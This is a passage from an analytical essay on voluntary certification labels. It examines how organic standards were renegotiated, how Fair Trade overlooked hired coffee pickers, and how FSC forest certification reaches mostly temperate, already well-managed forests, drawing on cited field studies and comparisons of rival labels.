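Daniel Jaffee and Philip Howard, in *Corporate Cooptation of Organic and Fair Trade Standards* (2010), argue that organic food's success attracted large companies, which then took part in renegotiating its standards. Events in 2005 fit this argument well. Arthur Harvey, a blueberry grower from Maine, had sued USDA, and a federal appeals court agreed with him that the Act didn't allow synthetic ingredients in processed food labelled organic. The ruling would have hurt companies selling organic biscuits and ready meals far more than those selling apples. Grist reported that a trade group representing Kraft and Dean Foods quietly pressed Congress to change the law. That autumn, Congress did so through a rider to an agricultural spending bill, which allowed the synthetic ingredients to stay.

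In 2013, USDA made a less conspicuous change to how substances stay on the federal list. Permission for each substance expires after five years unless the government renews it, a process known as "sunset" review. Renewal used to need the support of two-thirds of the board, but since the change, removal has needed two-thirds instead. On a full board of fifteen, six members can now keep a substance that the other nine want to remove, whereas six votes against renewal were once enough to remove it. The change made the label's threshold easier to meet but left the list of harms the same.

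Other changes made the rules stricter. Since 2010, organic dairy cows have had to graze for at least 120 days a year and get at least 30% of their feed from pasture during the grazing season. In 2014, USDA stopped allowing growers of organic apples and pears to spray antibiotics against fire blight, a bacterial disease. USDA's Strengthening Organic Enforcement rule, which businesses had to follow from March 2024, required more traders to be certified and tightened the paperwork for imports.

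The enforcement rule improved checks on harms the standard already covered, without extending it to new ones. It also helped certified farms, which lose sales when somebody passes off ordinary grain as organic. The grazing rule likewise helped pasture-based dairies compete with feedlots. Established farms have reason to support a stricter rule if most of its cost falls on their rivals, but hardly any organic farm would have that advantage under a rule on wages.

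Enforcement also depends on having staff. In its *Recap of the Rescheduled Fall 2025 National Organic Standards Board Meeting*, the organic watchdog Cornucopia Institute puts recent cuts at USDA and its organic programme at about 30% and doubts that the programme can do more policing. The list of permitted inputs also keeps changing. A current proposal, summarised in congress.wiki's *National Organic Program*, would ease limits on methionine, an amino acid added to poultry feed, and let farmers treat livestock with the painkiller meloxicam. A longer list of permitted drugs could therefore be good for the animals.

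### Labels on top of the label

Groups that couldn't get a harm covered by the federal standard have started their own labels. CATA, a farmworker organisation, began pressing for workers' rights in organic agriculture in 1997. Its efforts led to the Agricultural Justice Project. The project's founding document, *Toward Social Justice and Economic Equity in the Food System* (Henderson, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2003), proposes a label as an economic incentive for just working conditions. The resulting Food Justice Certified label covers pay, safety and fairness.

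*Organic Farming Doesn't Mean Fairer Labor* (Romeo, 2016) reports that six farms in North America had the fair-labor label by December 2016, and more than 25 others were working towards it. The United States alone had about 14,000 organic farms. Swanton Berry Farm in California was one of the farms adopting the label, and its pay and benefits averaged about $18 an hour. It sold roughly 75% of its produce directly to customers, so it kept the share that middlemen would have taken. Even so, its founder, Jim Cochran, made only about $45,000 the year before.

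The Real Organic Project, which soil-based farmers started after losing the hydroponics vote, has done much better, with roughly a thousand certified farms within about six years. It requires crops to grow in soil and animals to live on pasture. Its founders already farmed that way, and so did many of the farms that joined. The project charges farms nothing and relies on donations. For farms that already comply, joining costs almost nothing, so even a small benefit from the label satisfies the participation condition. This suggests that the label mostly identifies farms that were already good and changes few of the others.

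Regenerative Organic Certified, launched in 2018, adds requirements for soil health, animal welfare and fairness to workers to the federal standard. Its founders included the clothing company Patagonia and the soap maker Dr. Bronner's, which buy crops, so it began with customers who wanted the extra rules. It has certified hundreds of farms and farm groups. None of the three labels has nearly the reach of the organic seal, in a market that NOFA-VT puts at more than $76 billion in 2025.

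### Congress or customers

If customers decided what the organic label covers, hens would probably have had access to soil years ago. In the trade association's 2026 survey, 67% of the heaviest buyers said the seal protects animals, compared with 51% of all consumers. Many certified firms also wanted the rule that would have required soil access. A new administration with a narrower reading of the Act withdrew it in 2018, and USDA acknowledged that it had reopened the question in response to the change of government. Public pressure had led USDA to drop its plan to allow sludge, irradiation and genetic engineering in 1998, but it did not prevent the 2018 withdrawal, even though opposition was almost as lopsided.

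It is harder to tell why the organic standard leaves out labour, because both the law and the market worked against a wage rule. The Act probably doesn't allow one, and most growers and newer shoppers weren't asking for one. The Food Justice Certified label offers a partial test, since federal law doesn't block it. Its failure to spread suggests that the Act wasn't the only obstacle, but doesn't show that a wage rule inside the organic standard would have failed too. The separate label had to win over shoppers who had never heard of it, many of whom thought organic already covered workers.

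The federal rule might be a better way to raise wages than a voluntary add-on. Feenstra told Type Investigations that better pay would probably add a cent or two to the shop price. Woodworth reported that a grower could lose a sale over a penny a box. A farm that raises wages on its own takes that risk, whereas a rule for every organic farm would raise its organic competitors' costs too. Organic farms would still have to compete with conventional ones, and some growers would leave.

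## Fair Trade and the question of which workers count

Fair Trade addresses how much people earn for growing food, which the organic label leaves out. Humanitarian organisations devised it to connect poor farmers who owned small plots in developing countries with sympathetic shoppers in rich ones. Many of these farmers hire pickers at harvest, who are usually poorer than the farmers themselves. For most of the label's history, certifiers rarely looked at what the pickers earned.

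### What the label pays for

Fairtrade International, based in Germany, owns the main certification scheme. It spells its label as one word, while "Fair Trade" also covers the wider movement and several rival labels. Nearly half of all certified farmers grow coffee.

A company that sells coffee under the Fair Trade label must pay growers the market price or a guaranteed minimum, whichever is higher. *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification* (Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn, 2022) describes the minimum as a way to cover the average cost of sustainable production and protect growers from a slump. The company must also pay a premium, which growers spend on community projects they choose by vote. In January 2011, the minimum for Central American coffee rose to $1.40 a pound and the premium to 20 cents, according to *Fair Trade and Free Entry* (de Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet, 2015). At those rates,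 growers would get $1.60 a pound, including the premium, if the market price were $1.00, and $2.20 if it were $2.00.

To qualify for Fair Trade certification, coffee growers must run small family farms and belong to a democratic cooperative, which does some of the work middlemen would otherwise do. The extra price of Fair Trade coffee is supposed to leave the farmer better off, unlike that of organic food, which mostly covers the cost of farming differently.

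The Fairtrade requirements that Dragusanu and colleagues list include paying hired workers at least the region's minimum or average wage and letting them bargain collectively. But Fairtrade has one standard for plantations and factories and another for groups of smallholders. The smallholder standard rested on the assumption that growers hired almost nobody, according to Cramer, Johnston and colleagues in *Fairtrade and Labour Markets in Ethiopia and Uganda*. Their earlier report, *Fairtrade, Employment and Poverty Reduction in Ethiopia and Uganda* (2014), notes that the certifier's published checklist paid little attention to wages on farms thought to have fewer than 20 workers. A coffee grower could therefore underpay fifteen pickers with little risk that an auditor would ask about their wages.

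### Who gained in Costa Rica

Pickers and farm labourers make up 61% of the people who work in Costa Rica's coffee sector. Farm owners make up 33%, and the remaining 6% mostly transport, store and sell the crop.

Dragusanu and colleagues studied every coffee mill in Costa Rica from 1999 to 2014. Mills choose whether to certify, so simply comparing certified and uncertified mills could mislead. In 2012 interviews, cooperatives most often said that growers turned to Fair Trade when they had trouble selling their coffee any other way. The researchers therefore compared each mill with itself over time. They also used the world coffee price, which no mill in the country controls, because a certificate is worth more when that price falls below the Fair Trade minimum.

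In those years, certified mills sold at higher prices, earned more, and were less likely to close. But each extra cent of Fair Trade price advantage raised the mills' average price by only 0.11 cents, which implies that they sold about 11% of their eligible coffee under the label.

The researchers then matched the mills with household surveys from 2001 to 2009, using the share of each district's coffee exports that came from certified mills. In a district with the average share, farm owners' incomes were 2.2% higher than in a district with no certified exports, and middlemen's incomes were 2.6% lower. Middlemen earned about 40% more than farm owners, so the label moved some money from higher earners to lower earners, as its founders intended. The incomes of pickers and labourers didn't measurably change.

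Cooperatives in Costa Rica often spend the premium on school buildings and scholarships, but the researchers found no rise in school enrolment for any group. The children of middlemen became 7.3 percentage points less likely to attend high school, probably because their parents lost income. These short-run effects don't include slower benefits such as credit or lasting ties with buyers.

Smaller studies that Dragusanu and colleagues review also find that higher prices for growers mostly don't reach the people they hire. In Oaxaca, Mexico, certified farms got 130% more for their coffee than conventional ones and paid 7% higher wages.

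### The pickers in Ethiopia and Uganda

Britain's Department for International Development paid about £693,000 for a team at SOAS, a college of the University of London, to study farm labourers directly. Between 2010 and 2013 the team worked at twelve sites that produced coffee or flowers in Ethiopia and coffee or tea in Uganda. Certified producer groups dominated some of the sites and were absent from others. Official population lists tend to miss seasonal workers in temporary shelters, so the researchers recorded the GPS position of every dwelling and drew random samples. They interviewed 1,700 people away from their workplaces.

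Manual workers in Fairtrade areas earned much less than those elsewhere in three of the four comparisons. Their average daily pay was 67% of the level elsewhere in both Ethiopian coffee and Ethiopian flowers, 74% in Ugandan tea and 99% in Ugandan coffee. After adjusting for factors such as schooling, sex and employer size, they earned less in Ugandan coffee too. Pickers didn't always benefit from the community projects either. One Ugandan tea cooperative had used its premium for modern toilets that only senior managers could use, and for a clinic that treated permanent factory staff for free but charged the temporary workers who plucked the tea.

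Fairtrade International (2014) replied that the study often compared small certified farms with large plantations, which can afford better conditions. For Ugandan coffee, where small farms could be compared with each other, it cited a chart in the study that showed workers in certified areas doing better on free meals, overtime pay and loans. The choice of comparison seems to reverse the result for overtime. Cramer and colleagues report that 7% of workers in the certified Ugandan coffee areas received overtime pay, against 94% in the other sites combined. The objection about size is weaker for wages, because the pay gap remained after the team adjusted for farm size.

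The Center for Global Development's *Million Dollar Question* (2014) identifies a more serious weakness in the study. The team had no data from before certification, so it couldn't tell whether the areas had been alike to begin with. Growers in a region with frequent droughts might seek the label because they are struggling, as the Costa Rican interviews also suggest. Local history can matter too. In one of the SOAS comparisons, an uncertified Ethiopian site was poorer and more remote than the certified one, yet its workers earned more. The researchers attribute this to an Italian coffee company that had been paying high prices to the local washing station for nearly two decades. The wage gap may reflect that company's effect as much as Fairtrade's.

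So the study is weak evidence that Fairtrade lowers wages. It is much better evidence that growers in these areas hire a lot of labour, because that finding doesn't depend on comparing one place with another. The finding also contradicts the assumption behind the smallholder standard. The Costa Rican result is a more reliable estimate of the label's effect, and it is close to zero. SOAS's *Agricultural Certification Schemes in Developing Countries* summarises a later review of 43 quantitative evaluations of farm certification schemes, which found slightly higher incomes from certified crops and slightly lower wages.

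### Why growers gain so little

Growers who earn little from the label can't pass much on to their pickers. De Janvry and his co-authors explain the small gain with a simple formula. For each pound of coffee that a cooperative certifies,

*gain = share sold as Fair Trade × (premium + any gap between the minimum and the market price) − cost of certification*

A certificate lets a cooperative offer coffee under the label, but it doesn't guarantee a buyer. Any cooperative that meets the rules can join. When the label looks profitable, more of them join and each sells a smaller share of its crop as Fair Trade, until the expected gain is about zero. If the premium is 10 cents, certification costs 3 cents and the market price is above the minimum, a cooperative breaks even when it sells 30% of its coffee under the label.

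De Janvry and colleagues tested this on the records of a large association of Guatemalan cooperatives, covering 11,602 deliveries and 3,764 sales between 1997 and 2009. The association sometimes split one delivery between Fair Trade and ordinary buyers, so the prices of the same beans could be compared across the two markets. It never sold more than 28% of its certified coffee as Fair Trade, and the share fell to 13% during the coffee crisis of the early 2000s, when the label was most valuable. In 2001–03 the Fair Trade price was 60 cents above a market price of 61 cents, but the gain averaged over all the certified coffee was 10.4 cents.

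Over the thirteen years, cooperatives gained an average of 2.5 cents a pound after paying for certification, but in the last five they lost 1.2 cents a pound. The thirteen-year average was worth $20 to $50 a year to the median grower. Cooperatives may have kept their certificates through the bad years as insurance against another crash.

On these numbers, a grower couldn't afford to raise pickers' wages much, so a strict wage rule would fail the participation condition on many farms. In the orchard example, every farm that left took its labelled sales with it. But at least 72% of the certified coffee was already going to ordinary buyers, so many growers could leave without reducing what shoppers bought under the label. The remaining growers would sell more of their crop at the higher price. If the Guatemalan association had sold all its coffee that way, it would have averaged 135 cents a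 pound instead of 115. De Janvry and colleagues mention tighter entry rules as a possible remedy, but they expect rival labels to undercut them and point out that the scheme would be turning away poor growers.

A shortage of willing growers therefore doesn't explain the gap very well. The founders' picture of a family farm probably explains more, and smallholders have since gained the power to defend it. Smallholder groups had no votes when the international body began in 1997, but by 2014 they held half the seats in its general assembly and four of the eleven on its board. Certifiers earned a fee for each certification, so they had no reason to want fewer applicants.

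### What shoppers pay for

In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira found that coffee sold almost 10% more with a Fair Trade label than with a generic placebo label at the same price. They ran the experiment in 2008 and 2009 in 26 stores of an American grocery chain, using its two best-selling bulk coffees. They used a placebo label because any new label might catch a shopper's eye.

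The researchers then raised the prices of the labelled coffees. Sales of the more expensive one held fairly steady after an 8% increase, but sales of the cheaper one fell by 30% after a 9% increase, as shoppers switched to cheap unlabelled coffees. In a 2006 survey, more than three-quarters of American coffee buyers had said they would pay at least 50 cents a pound extra for Fair Trade, a premium of about 16%. Some of them evidently would, but shoppers who buy the cheaper coffee seem to want the label mainly when it doesn't raise the price.

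The experiment measured how much shoppers valued the words "Fair Trade" but can't show whom they thought they were helping. The approved marketing text promised that "all farmers and farm workers benefit" from the premiums. A shopper who believed this, like the Berkeley woman who bought organic food partly for the workers' sake, had no reason to pay more for an actual wage rule.

There is some evidence that shoppers will pay more to support hired workers when a label is explicitly about them. In an earlier experiment by Hiscox in a New York store, a label about fair labour standards in factories raised sales by about 10%, and sales rose further when the store also raised the price. Hainmueller and colleagues think early tests of this kind were too loosely designed to isolate the label's effect.

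### Room for big brands

In 2010, Jaffee and Howard argued that large companies had co-opted both organic and Fair Trade standards. Their later paper, *Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (2016), describes several ways in which Fair Trade became easier for large companies to use.

Under the early American rules, a company had to buy at least 5% of its volume of a product on Fair Trade terms to use the label. The American licensing body had dropped this minimum by 2000, when Starbucks joined with less than 1% of its coffee. Small companies that sold only Fair Trade goods complained that Starbucks was getting the same reputation for a fraction of the cost. For products like chocolate bars, Fairtrade International let companies use a modified label if as little as 20% of the contents were certified. A 2013 survey found that most consumers couldn't tell the modified label from the full one.

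The minimum price also lost value because it wasn't linked to inflation. For coffee, it was $1.26 a pound in 1988. Jaffee and Howard calculate that by 2014, despite several increases, it was worth only 96 cents in 1988 money and would have had to rise to $2.70 to recover its original value.

These changes reduced how much a company had to buy, or how much a grower received, for the same label, but none removed a harm from the list. Growers had a reason to accept some of these changes because they were short of buyers. Smallholder groups sold only 31% of their harvests on Fair Trade terms in 2011, and worldwide Fair Trade sales grew from less than $1 billion in 2001 to more than $7 billion as supermarkets and big brands joined.

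### The split of 2011

Fairtrade International already certified plantations for some crops, including tea, bananas and flowers, and these plantations employed 187,500 hired workers in 2012. But it excluded plantations that grew coffee, cocoa, sugar and a few other crops, which together brought in 76% of Fair Trade revenue. Pickers on large coffee estates therefore couldn't benefit from the label.

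In 2011 Fairtrade International's American member, Fair Trade USA, announced it was leaving to set up its own certification, open to plantations in every crop and to growers outside cooperatives. Its chief executive, Paul Rice, said the old rules shut out hired workers, whom he called "the poorest of the poor". The SOAS findings partly support his argument. Larger farms in Ethiopia and Uganda tended to offer more days of work, and often better pay, than small ones. Larger farms are also much easier to inspect than thousands of scattered plots.

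Smallholder groups feared that big companies would move their orders from cooperatives to estates, which can supply large volumes from one place. The fear was reasonable, since much certified coffee was already going unsold as Fair Trade. Certifying an estate also doesn't guarantee much to its workers. The owner doesn't have to pass on the higher price, and a committee decides how to spend the premium. According to Cramer and colleagues, the only certified flower farm in the SOAS study routinely violated its workers' basic rights, even though the plantation standard required auditors to check.

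Starbucks, Dole and Green Mountain Coffee stayed with Fair Trade USA, which suited companies that wanted to buy from estates. It's difficult to say whether the change was meant for the workers or for the buyers, since it served both. Jaffee and Howard compared the labels on sale in the United States and judged Fair Trade USA's standard for farmworkers the least rigorous. The table gives the labour rules as they stood between 2014 and 2016.

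| Label | Plantations | Minimum purchase by a brand | Certified share of a mixed product | Rules for hired workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Trade USA | Any crop | None | 20% | General; no binding living-wage rule |
| Fairtrade America (Fairtrade International's US label) | Some crops, but not coffee or cocoa | None | 20% | Strictest; progress towards living wages required |
| Fair for Life (created by a Swiss certifier) | Any crop | Yes | 80% | Detailed; no binding living-wage rule |
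| Small Producers' Symbol (owned by smallholder groups) | None | 5%, rising to 25% | 50% | None |

Three of these labels were newer than Fair Trade USA's and at least as strict on most points in the table, although Fischer and Lyon's model implies that a new rival would be looser. Each was strictest where its owners had most at stake. The smallholders' own label set higher minimum prices than Fairtrade International's and made brands buy more each year, but had no rules for the workers smallholders hire. Fair for Life also inspected working conditions at the companies that bought and sold the goods, which in practice kept out most large multinationals.

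### From twenty workers to ten

Before 2014, certified plantations had to pay the national minimum wage, which many people consider too low to live on in most poor countries. Fairtrade International revised its plantation standard that year with help from international unions. The new standard strengthened protection for union organising and required employers to make progress towards a living wage, but not to pay one immediately.

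Change for the pickers on small farms took longer. Fairtrade's first response to the SOAS team was hostile and included legal threats, which it later withdrew. It then conceded in its report for 2014 that workers on smallholder farms had been "largely overlooked". When Fairtrade consulted on changing the smallholder standard in 2018, many of its members objected. SOAS points out that most of those members were farmers and so employers.

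The revised standard, published in April 2019, applied the checks on working conditions to farms with at least 10 workers, so a grower with 15 pickers was now covered. It also strengthened the requirement to give workers employment contracts, but only for permanent staff, and most of the people the SOAS team had set out to study were casual or seasonal.

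## Forest certification and the forests it reaches

The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) standard has fewer gaps than Fairtrade's rules for small farms, which overlooked hired pickers. It requires certifiers to assess logging rates, wildlife, streams, pay, safety, land rights and the claims of indigenous peoples. But it covers only forests whose managers seek certification, and the people clearing the forests that most worried FSC's founders rarely seek it.

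### The campaign against tropical timber

In 1987 Friends of the Earth published a *Good Wood Guide* that sorted hundreds of British firms, mainly by whether they sold tropical timber. It listed Harrods and the DIY chain B&Q among the firms helping to destroy the rainforests. Other firms earned its seal of approval by selling temperate wood, regardless of the condition of temperate forests, and the campaigners dropped the seal in 1990. Synnott (2005), FSC's first director, recounts this in *Some notes on the early years of FSC*.

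Friends of the Earth also wanted governments to study labelling. In 1989 Britain put the idea to the International Tropical Timber Organization, whose members are the governments of countries that produce or buy tropical wood. Malaysia, supported by Indonesia and Cameroon, strongly opposed it, and Britain removed all mention of labels from the proposal's aims. A survey for the same organisation had found only about 200,000 hectares of tropical moist forest under sustained timber management in the countries it examined. Supporters of a label concluded that they would have to create it themselves.

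Planning for FSC began before the Rio Earth Summit of June 1992, although many accounts trace it to the summit, where governments failed to agree a binding forest treaty. A meeting in Washington elected an interim board in March 1992, and the founding assembly followed in October 1993. The failure at Rio probably won FSC allies. Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007), in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, say it led many leading environmental groups to promote certification.

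Synnott denies that FSC was meant to focus on the tropics. Some founders cared most about clear-felling in temperate and northern forests, and the early meetings agreed to cover every type of forest, so judging FSC on rainforests alone would be unfair. Still, the pressure on shops had come from tropical deforestation. Several founders also wanted an alternative to boycotts, which did not reward careful tropical foresters.

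### Where the certified forest is

By the end of 2025, FSC had certified 171.4 million hectares. Only 13.5 million, about 8%, were tropical, although the tropics hold nearly half of the world's forest. Europe has the largest share of the certified area, according to FSC's *Reflections on 2025 and looking to the year ahead*. Many people in the early 1990s expected FSC to concentrate on small, community-run forests, but communities hold just 211 of its 1,678 forest management certificates.

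FSC's main rival is PEFC, the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, which European forest owners started in 1999. PEFC endorses national schemes instead of applying a single standard of its own. The table compares its certified area in December 2019, from PEFC (2020), with the latest figures from PEFC (2025).

| Region | 2019, million hectares | 2025, million hectares | Share in 2025 |
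|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 171 | 161.3 | 54% |
| Europe | 117 | 81.8 | 28% |
| Oceania | 12 | 17.7 | 6% |
| Asia | 16 | 17.6 | 6% |
| Central and South America | 9.7 | 12.0 | 4% |
| Africa | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2% |

Most of the European decline came when certification stopped in Russia and Belarus after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Mostly tropical countries and territories, such as Brazil, Malaysia and the Republic of Congo, together have about 25 million PEFC-certified hectares, or 8% of the total, compared with 128 million in Canada alone. Some forests hold both certificates, so adding the two labels' totals would count them twice.

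FSC's certified tropical area grew by 7.3% in 2025, about as fast as its total, and its area in Africa grew by 18% to 11.2 million hectares, according to FSC Africa's *African impact*. Even 13.5 million hectares is far more than the 200,000 that the 1980s survey found, though the two figures measure different things.

### The loggers who didn't apply

In August 1991 Synnott met the owner of a logging company in Bolivia who hated the idea of certification. The owner was cutting the most accessible mahogany in his concession as fast as he could, and any serious enforcement, even of existing law, would have ended his business. A neighbouring manager planned to take all the best mahogany within five years, close the sawmill and live on the interest, which he called a sustained yield. Synnott took the owner's anger as a sign that certification would work, but the label was going to be voluntary,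 so the owner could ignore it.

Neither man would have met the participation condition, because complying would have cost them most of their profit. A Swedish forest company was in nearly the opposite position. The law already made it replant, hardly anyone wanted to turn its land into pasture, and it had professional foresters with maps and plans. It also sold paper and timber to Britain and Germany, where campaigners were picketing or shaming the shops. For such a company, a certificate cost little beyond the audit and some changes in practice, and it protected sales to important customers.

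In much of the tropics, farming is the biggest threat to forests. Suppose a hectare of rainforest earns its owner $20 a year from careful logging and would earn $60 as pasture. If certification raised the price of the timber by a tenth, logging would earn $22, and even doubling the price would bring it only to $40. Once the forest is cleared, the owner sells cattle, and beef buyers don't ask for a forest certificate. FSC forbids its members to clear forest for farmland, with narrow exceptions, but the rule requires little of companies that never planned to do so and keeps out those that did.

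Certification began in Mexico in the mid-1990s with money from the World Bank and American foundations, and its promoters concentrated on forests that were already well run. Forest managers in the northern state of Durango sought certification because they wanted to sell to Europe, while government agencies in the south offered incentives for it because they lacked the staff to enforce forest law. At least 100 Mexican forests had obtained FSC certificates by about 2014, but only 48 still held one.

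Tropical producers gain when they can find a buyer. In the Uatumã Reserve in the Brazilian Amazon, a community association sells certified resins and oils for perfumes and cosmetics. FSC reports that the association's price for breu, a resin once used mainly to waterproof boats, rose from 1 real a kilo to 8. FSC credits both local processing and the certificate for the increase, but doesn't separate their effects.

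### Three chambers

FSC's members, more than 1,200 people and organisations in over 90 countries, vote on what the standard should contain. At first, members with economic interests, such as loggers, traders and retailers, held a quarter of the votes. Since 1996 they have had their own chamber with a third of the votes, alongside social and environmental chambers. A motion needs support from all three, so any chamber can block a change. At the latest general assembly, in Panama in October 2025, members voted on 36 motions and passed 16.

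This gives some outsiders a say that the pickers in the orchard example never had. In 1993, after comments from an international federation of building and wood workers, the drafters of FSC's principles added a requirement to follow specific international labour conventions. That summer they also wrote a separate principle for indigenous peoples, because they couldn't find wording that protected both indigenous peoples and other local communities. Synnott thinks the labour rules did much to win over unions and indigenous groups. By 2012 the standard's criteria included living wages, which the organic label has never covered.

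Rainforest Alliance, a New York environmental group, had launched its own certification programme in 1990 with a much shorter list. Its three criteria covered watersheds, timber yields and the well-being of local people. The group thought it wouldn't be prudent to insist on preserving biodiversity, which it said was best protected where there was no development at all. It didn't have to satisfy a panel of other environmental groups when it made that choice, and later versions of its standard added the missing subjects.

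Through FSC's economic chamber, firms can vote against a rule that would make certification unprofitable for them and remind other members that they might leave if it passes. Indigenous peoples have only an advisory committee, although FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists a proposal to give them a fourth chamber.

### Plantations

The first forests to be certified, in 1990, were state-owned teak plantations in Java. But some campaigners thought large commercial plantations had no place in a scheme for good forestry. They pointed to plantations of a single foreign species that had replaced natural forest and displaced the people who used it. The World Rainforest Movement, a campaign network, led this opposition and also objected to inviting large logging firms to the founding meetings.

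The drafters changed their minds several times about how to treat plantations. A 1992 draft included a principle on plantations, a version in August 1993 dropped it, and Synnott wrote a complete separate standard for them the same month. The founding assembly received both documents but spent its time on other conflicts. FSC eventually admitted plantations, but refused most of those that had replaced natural forest after November 1994.

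FSC's 1994 cutoff for clearing forest satisfied people who feared that a company would clear a rainforest, plant acacia and get a green label. But a company that had cleared forest in 1996 could do nothing later to qualify, so FSC had no influence over it. In 2022 FSC's members moved the cutoff to the end of 2020. A company that cleared forest between the two dates can now apply if it remedies the social and environmental damage.

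The change can benefit pulp companies, but communities affected by deforestation were also among those who urged FSC to speed up and expand this system of remedy, at a forum it held in Jakarta in June 2025. The companies that harmed them are more likely to pay for repairs if they can earn a certificate by doing so. The change opens certification to more land with a history of harm, but it also requires someone to measure that harm, which the old rule did not.

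### Intact forests

The argument over intact forest landscapes, large areas with little sign of roads, settlement or other disturbance, lasted eleven years. Most of these forests are in the Amazon, the Congo Basin, Canada and Russia. In 2014 FSC's members passed Motion 65, which led to a rule that certified companies must set aside 80% of the intact forest in their concessions. Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests* describes the old policy as a ban on logging there, but the 80% figure, from ATIBT's *FSC GA* (2025), is more precise. ATIBT, a trade body for tropical timber, had an interest in showing that the rule was unworkable.

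According to ATIBT, the rule would have required some companies to stop using more than half of their concession, and some in the Congo Basin gave up their certificates. Studies of the rule's regional effects, which members requested in 2017, found that certified concessions contained between 0.6% and 7% of the intact forest in the landscapes around them. Even if every company had kept its certificate and followed the rule, it could have protected at most about 5.6% of the intact forest in any of those landscapes.

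The companies could also seek certification from PEFC instead of FSC. PEFC certified its first forest in the Republic of Congo in 2024, according to PEFC's *Statistics, facts & figures* (2025), and had 3.3 million certified hectares there by the end of 2025. That doesn't prove that loggers switched to PEFC to escape the 80% rule, but FSC's members knew that loggers had an alternative.

In Panama a large majority voted for Motion 45, which replaces the fixed percentage with rules for each region based on measured results. Joeri Zwerts, a Utrecht ecologist and member of the environmental chamber, wrote the motion, and WWF supported it. Zwerts argued that governments had already assigned these areas for logging, so if a certified company couldn't work there, an uncertified or illegal one would. He also warned that without the change FSC would quickly become irrelevant in the Amazon.

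Zwerts's argument depends on somebody else wanting the concession. Where that is true, a strict rule protects nothing once the company leaves, as in the orchard example, where 25 farms went back to spraying. But remote forest may not be worth logging without a good market, and there the old rule did protect trees. The argument could also justify relaxing almost any rule that a logger finds expensive. Greenpeace International might have made these points in the environmental chamber, but it had given up its membership in 2018. TTJ, a timber trade journal, reported that Greenpeace had come to see certification as a "helpful but inefficient tool" for saving forests.

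The new approach would require companies to measure wildlife, how well patches of forest connect, and human pressure, all of which FSC had monitored poorly. The standard would cover more but lose its clearest limit. Its strictness will depend on regional rules that FSC still has to develop. FSC had already tried a version of this in Brazil, Canada, Peru and the Republic of Congo, and found that national committees couldn't repeat the work for one landscape after another.

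### A label from the industry

The American Forest & Paper Association, the trade association for American forest companies, created the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) in the mid-1990s in response to FSC. BuildingGreen's *Alternative Forestry Certifications Challenge the FSC* (2000) reported that some firms found FSC's environmental rules and paperwork too burdensome. SFI now belongs to PEFC's network, and its 145 million hectares in Canada and the United States make up nearly half of PEFC's total.

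*Governing Through Markets* (2004), by Benjamin Cashore, Graeme Auld and Deanna Newsom, compares Sweden, Germany, Britain, the United States and British Columbia to explain why forest owners chose FSC or a rival program. FSC did better where companies exported to markets that campaigners could reach, where a few large firms controlled much of the forest, and where the public was already angry about forestry. Sweden's industrial companies backed FSC, which endorsed its first national standard there, but small Swedish owners mostly preferred PEFC. American companies sold mainly at home and had a strong trade association that could build them an alternative.

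Germany's many small woodland owners, who are hard for campaigners to target individually, largely chose PEFC too. It covered 79.3% of German forest in 2024, against 10.9% for FSC, according to the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt). Buyers didn't always require a particular label. When the American DIY chain Home Depot announced a preference for wood from certified forests, it helped whichever label a supplier already had.

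SFI's written rules did not loosen in competition with FSC, although Fischer and Lyon's model, described earlier, suggests that an industry label will loosen its standard when it has to compete. Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott (2020), in *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?*, compared the written rules of SFI and FSC's American standard on 48 issues from 2008 to 2016. They took the issues from a report for the US Green Building Council, which had to decide which wood labels would earn credit in its LEED rating for buildings.

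The study measured strictness in three ways: how many issues a standard addresses, how many of its rules are mandatory and specific, and how demanding its limits are. The two labels addressed a similar number of issues, and that number barely changed, apart from both adding carbon emissions in 2010. Both labels made more of their rules mandatory and specific, and FSC did so by more. The limits were hard to add up because a rule on old trees and a rule on wages have no common unit. The table shows some of the differences in 2016.

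| Issue | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing forest for other uses | Forbidden, except on limited areas with clear conservation benefits | No specific policy |
| Old-growth forest | Usually mapped for conservation; no harvest of the oldest "legacy" trees | Support for conservation programmes; no duty to identify or restore it |
| Indigenous peoples | Free, prior and informed consent, on public and private land | Written policy that recognises their rights |
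| Threatened species | Survey for them, or assume they are present | Programme to protect them at known sites |
| Wages | Written commitment to comply with prevailing-wage law | Training on wage rules |

So a count of subjects makes the two labels look alike, and the US Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* called them "very similar in many regards". But the rows show that a count can mislead. SFI covers wages and old-growth forest, but its requirements cost a company little. They resemble the written pay policy that would have let River Safe add wages to its list without raising anyone's pay. Judge-Lord and colleagues also found that the rules FSC added were more likely to impose costs on companies, while many of the rules SFI added may have benefited them.

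The study is good evidence against a race to the bottom in the written standards, but it doesn't cover how strictly auditors applied them or which forests were enrolled. FSC could keep tightening its American standard partly because companies that disliked the stricter rules could use another label.

### What certificates change on the ground

As with the Costa Rican coffee mills, simply comparing certified and uncertified forests would mislead, here because well-managed forests are more likely to apply. The best-known attempt to avoid this is *Does eco-certification stem tropical deforestation?* (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter 2018), which studies Mexico. The details here come from the 2015 working paper of the same title (Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter 2015).

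One study used satellite images with 30-metre resolution to measure how much forest 3,010 Mexican logging areas lost each year from 2001 to 2012. Of these areas, 64 held an FSC certificate at some point. The certified areas were larger, less populated and farther from cities than the others. To account for such differences, the study followed each area over time, which removed the effect of permanent features such as steep slopes. It also compared certified areas with uncertified ones in the same region that had looked equally likely to apply for certification. A third test covered only the 64 areas and compared their certified years with their other years.

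These tests found no significant effect on deforestation. Tests for the years just before certification, for northern and southern Mexico separately, and for forests that log only selected trees also found none. Most of the estimates pointed towards slightly more clearing.

This result is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. The average forest in the sample was losing only about 0.1% of its area a year, so there was little clearing to prevent. In the matched comparison, the estimated effect was no bigger than its standard error, and the figures are consistent with a true cut in deforestation of about a quarter. The satellites also couldn't show thinning, soil damage or loss of wildlife under an unbroken canopy, which a logging standard might do more to reduce.

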